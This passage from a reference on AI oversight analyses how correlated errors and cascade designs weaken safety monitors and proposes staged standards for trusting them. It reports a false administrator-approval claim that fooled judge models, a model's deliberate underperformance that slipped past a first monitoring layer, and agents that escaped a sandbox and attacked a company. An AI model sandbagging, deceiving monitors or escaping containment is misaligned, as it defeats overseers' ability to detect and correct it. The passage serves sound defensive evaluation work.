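$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

If two monitors each miss a fraction $m = 10\%$ of harmful sessions, both miss the same session 1% of the time if their misses are independent, but 5.5% of the time if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. In the second case, when one monitor misses a harmful session, the other has a 55% chance of missing it too.

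Engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by different people would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Individually, the programs were very reliable. In a million tests, six never failed and the worst failed less than 1% of the time.

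If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, which was overwhelming evidence against independence. One program failed on 323 tests, and a program from the other university failed on all of them, so using the second program as a backup would have prevented none of the first program's failures.

Part of the reason is that people find the same things difficult. For example, more than one programmer forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. The students' inexperience doesn't seem to explain the result, since the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson caution that their finding concerns one task and does not show that redundancy is worthless. Advocates of redundant programming criticised the study, and in *A Reply to the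 Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

Language models used as monitors can share weaknesses too. Ray's false claim of an administrator's approval fooled most of the judge models tested, so a company that combined several of those judges would have several monitors with the same weakness. The UK AI Security Institute also warns that models from one family may share blind spots. Two monitors that read different things, such as activations and actions, may make less correlated errors, but the company still has to measure the correlation.

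The way a company combines its monitors matters as much as the correlation between their errors. The calculation above assumes that either monitor can raise the alarm, which reduces misses but can nearly double false alarms. In a cascade, the second monitor checks only the cases that the first one flags. The main benefit is fewer false alarms, but the system catches a harmful case only if both monitors flag it, so it misses at least as many as the first monitor would alone. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful cases will together miss 19% if their errors are independent. Correlation helps in a cascade, and at a correlation of 0.5 they miss 14.5%.

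Littlewood and Rushby's account of a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows the danger. A fault stopped one of the fuel computers from sending its commands, and two engines ran dry although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had a separate low-fuel alarm, but another computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms.

OpenAI's monitoring system is at least partly a cascade. Activation classifiers check every token the model produces and escalate possible problems to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, and running the investigators on everything would presumably cost far more. But if later layers receive only what the first layer escalates, they can't catch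 what it misses. In OpenAI's adversarial tests, the first layer missed nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's deliberate underperformance at programming.

The system did well in a more favourable test. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the activity of the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In the replay, the expanded system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. This is good evidence that the system can catch a repeat of that attack, but much weaker evidence about other attacks, because OpenAI already knew about this one when it expanded the system.

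### A staged standard

The following standard is this reference's own synthesis, not an established one. It puts the different kinds of evidence in an order that lets a team discover a bad monitor before depending on it:

1. **Write down the assumptions and test each one.** A theorem helps here because its assumptions are explicit. A monitor without a theorem has assumptions too, for example that harmful plans appear in the chain of thought.
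2. **Compare the monitor with a simple baseline.** If a plain probe with the same data and tuning does equally well, the team can't cite the monitor's mathematics as a reason to trust it on untested cases.
3. **Test it on kinds of harm left out of its training.** The team reports recall for each kind separately.
4. **Have an outside team replicate the result.** The outsiders rebuild the monitor from its description and try it on other models.
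5. **Let opponents attack it.** They know how the monitor works and have a stated budget. The miss rate they achieve is the one to use wherever real opponents can adapt.
6. **Run a trial with random audits.** The monitor raises alarms, but nobody relies on its silence yet. Auditors draw sessions from a list that doesn't depend on the monitor's own logs.
7. **Rely on it for a stated use, with conditions for withdrawal.** The team fixes the conditions in advance and names somebody with the authority to act on them.

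Reasonable conditions for withdrawal include an update to the monitored model, a successful attack by outsiders, a drop in the share of sessions the monitor reads, and audit results that contradict the claimed miss rate. The betting tests described earlier suit the audits because a team can check the results as often as it likes. After an update, the monitor goes back to the first stage, but the team can reuse many of its test cases.

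According to Help Net Security, OpenAI already expects staff to pause the flagged activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. A company could apply the same principle to the monitor itself and stop relying on it whenever nobody can explain a failed check.

A team does not have to complete every stage for every use. The stages it needs depend on how much harm the monitor's errors would allow.

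### Two uses of the same monitor

The harm that remains after monitoring is

$$\text{residual harm} = \text{base rate} \times \text{miss rate}.$$

The base rate should include only harm that nothing else would stop, and the company should measure the miss rate on those same cases. In the running example, 100 sessions per million are harmful. The table applies several miss rates from earlier invented examples:

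| Situation | Miss rate | Harmful sessions missed per million | Harmful sessions flagged per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real harm resembles the test cases | 5% | 5 | 95 |
| 30% of harm is of a new kind | 21.5% | 21.5 | 78.5 |
| Half the harmful sessions are among those the monitor never reads | 55% | 55 | 45 |
| Opponents find versions that score below the threshold | 61% | 61 | 39 |

The first case is a company that uses the monitor to choose sessions for human review. Even in the worst row, reviewers would find 39 harmful sessions among the roughly 10,000 flagged, compared with an expected one in 10,000 sessions picked at random. The company can therefore start using the monitor this way after the first three stages, as long as it keeps auditing some unflagged sessions. It should stop if flagged sessions prove no more likely to be harmful than random ones. The main danger is that managers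 start to treat unflagged sessions as safe and cut back other safeguards, so that the company relies on the monitor as a barrier without having decided to.

If the monitor is the only barrier, every miss results in harm, and the decision depends on how much harm the company can tolerate. If the harm is spam and the company can accept 10 successful attempts per million sessions, a 5% miss rate is low enough but 61% is not, so the adaptive test result is decisive. The company would also have to accept blocking about 10,000 harmless sessions per million.

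Now suppose that all 100 harmful sessions are attempts at something catastrophic, and the company will accept at most one success per billion sessions. A billion sessions would contain 100,000 attempts, so the miss rate would have to be at most 0.001%. The monitor's 5% miss rate is 5,000 times too high. Showing a miss rate of at most 0.001% with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent harmful test cases without a miss, and even that result would be unreliable against attackers who adapt.

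Adding a simple gate with a 1% chance of being imperfect would reduce the expected number of successes per billion sessions from 5,000 to at most 50, assuming no mistake affects both safeguards. Against opponents who always get past the learned monitor, there would be a 99% chance of no successes and a 1% chance of up to 100,000. Neither result meets the company's limit. The company would have to reduce the number of attempts, perhaps by restricting who can use the system, or find much stronger evidence that the gate is perfect. If it can do neither, it should not offer the dangerous capability.
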